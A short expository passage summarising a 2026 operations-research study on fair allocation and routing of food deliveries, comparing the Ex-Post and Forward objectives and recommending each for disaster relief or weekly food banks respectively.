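In *Sequential Fair Allocation and Routing in Nonprofit Operations*, Gao, Iravani and Sinclair (2026) found a mismatch of this kind in simulated food deliveries. A truck with a fixed supply visits several sites, and the driver learns each site's demand only on arrival. The planner decides the order of visits and how much to leave at each site. Two objectives from earlier research aim to raise the lowest fill rate, where a site's fill rate is the share of its demand that the truck meets. Gao and colleagues measured fairness separately, as the gap between the highest and lowest fill rates.

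Improving the objectives did not always improve this measure of fairness. Planning the route and the amounts together barely changed the objectives but substantially narrowed the gaps, mostly because the routes were better. A simple rule of first visiting the sites with the most variable demand, measured by the coefficient of variation, did almost as well as the best plan.

Which objective to use depends on whether people care about each trip or about the average over many trips. If two sites alternate between getting everything they need and getting half, so that one is always ahead, the gap is 0.5 on every trip but zero on average. The Ex-Post objective was better at narrowing the gap on a single trip, while the Forward objective suited fairness over repeated trips. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend Ex-Post for disaster relief, where there may be only one delivery, and Forward for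 weekly food banks.
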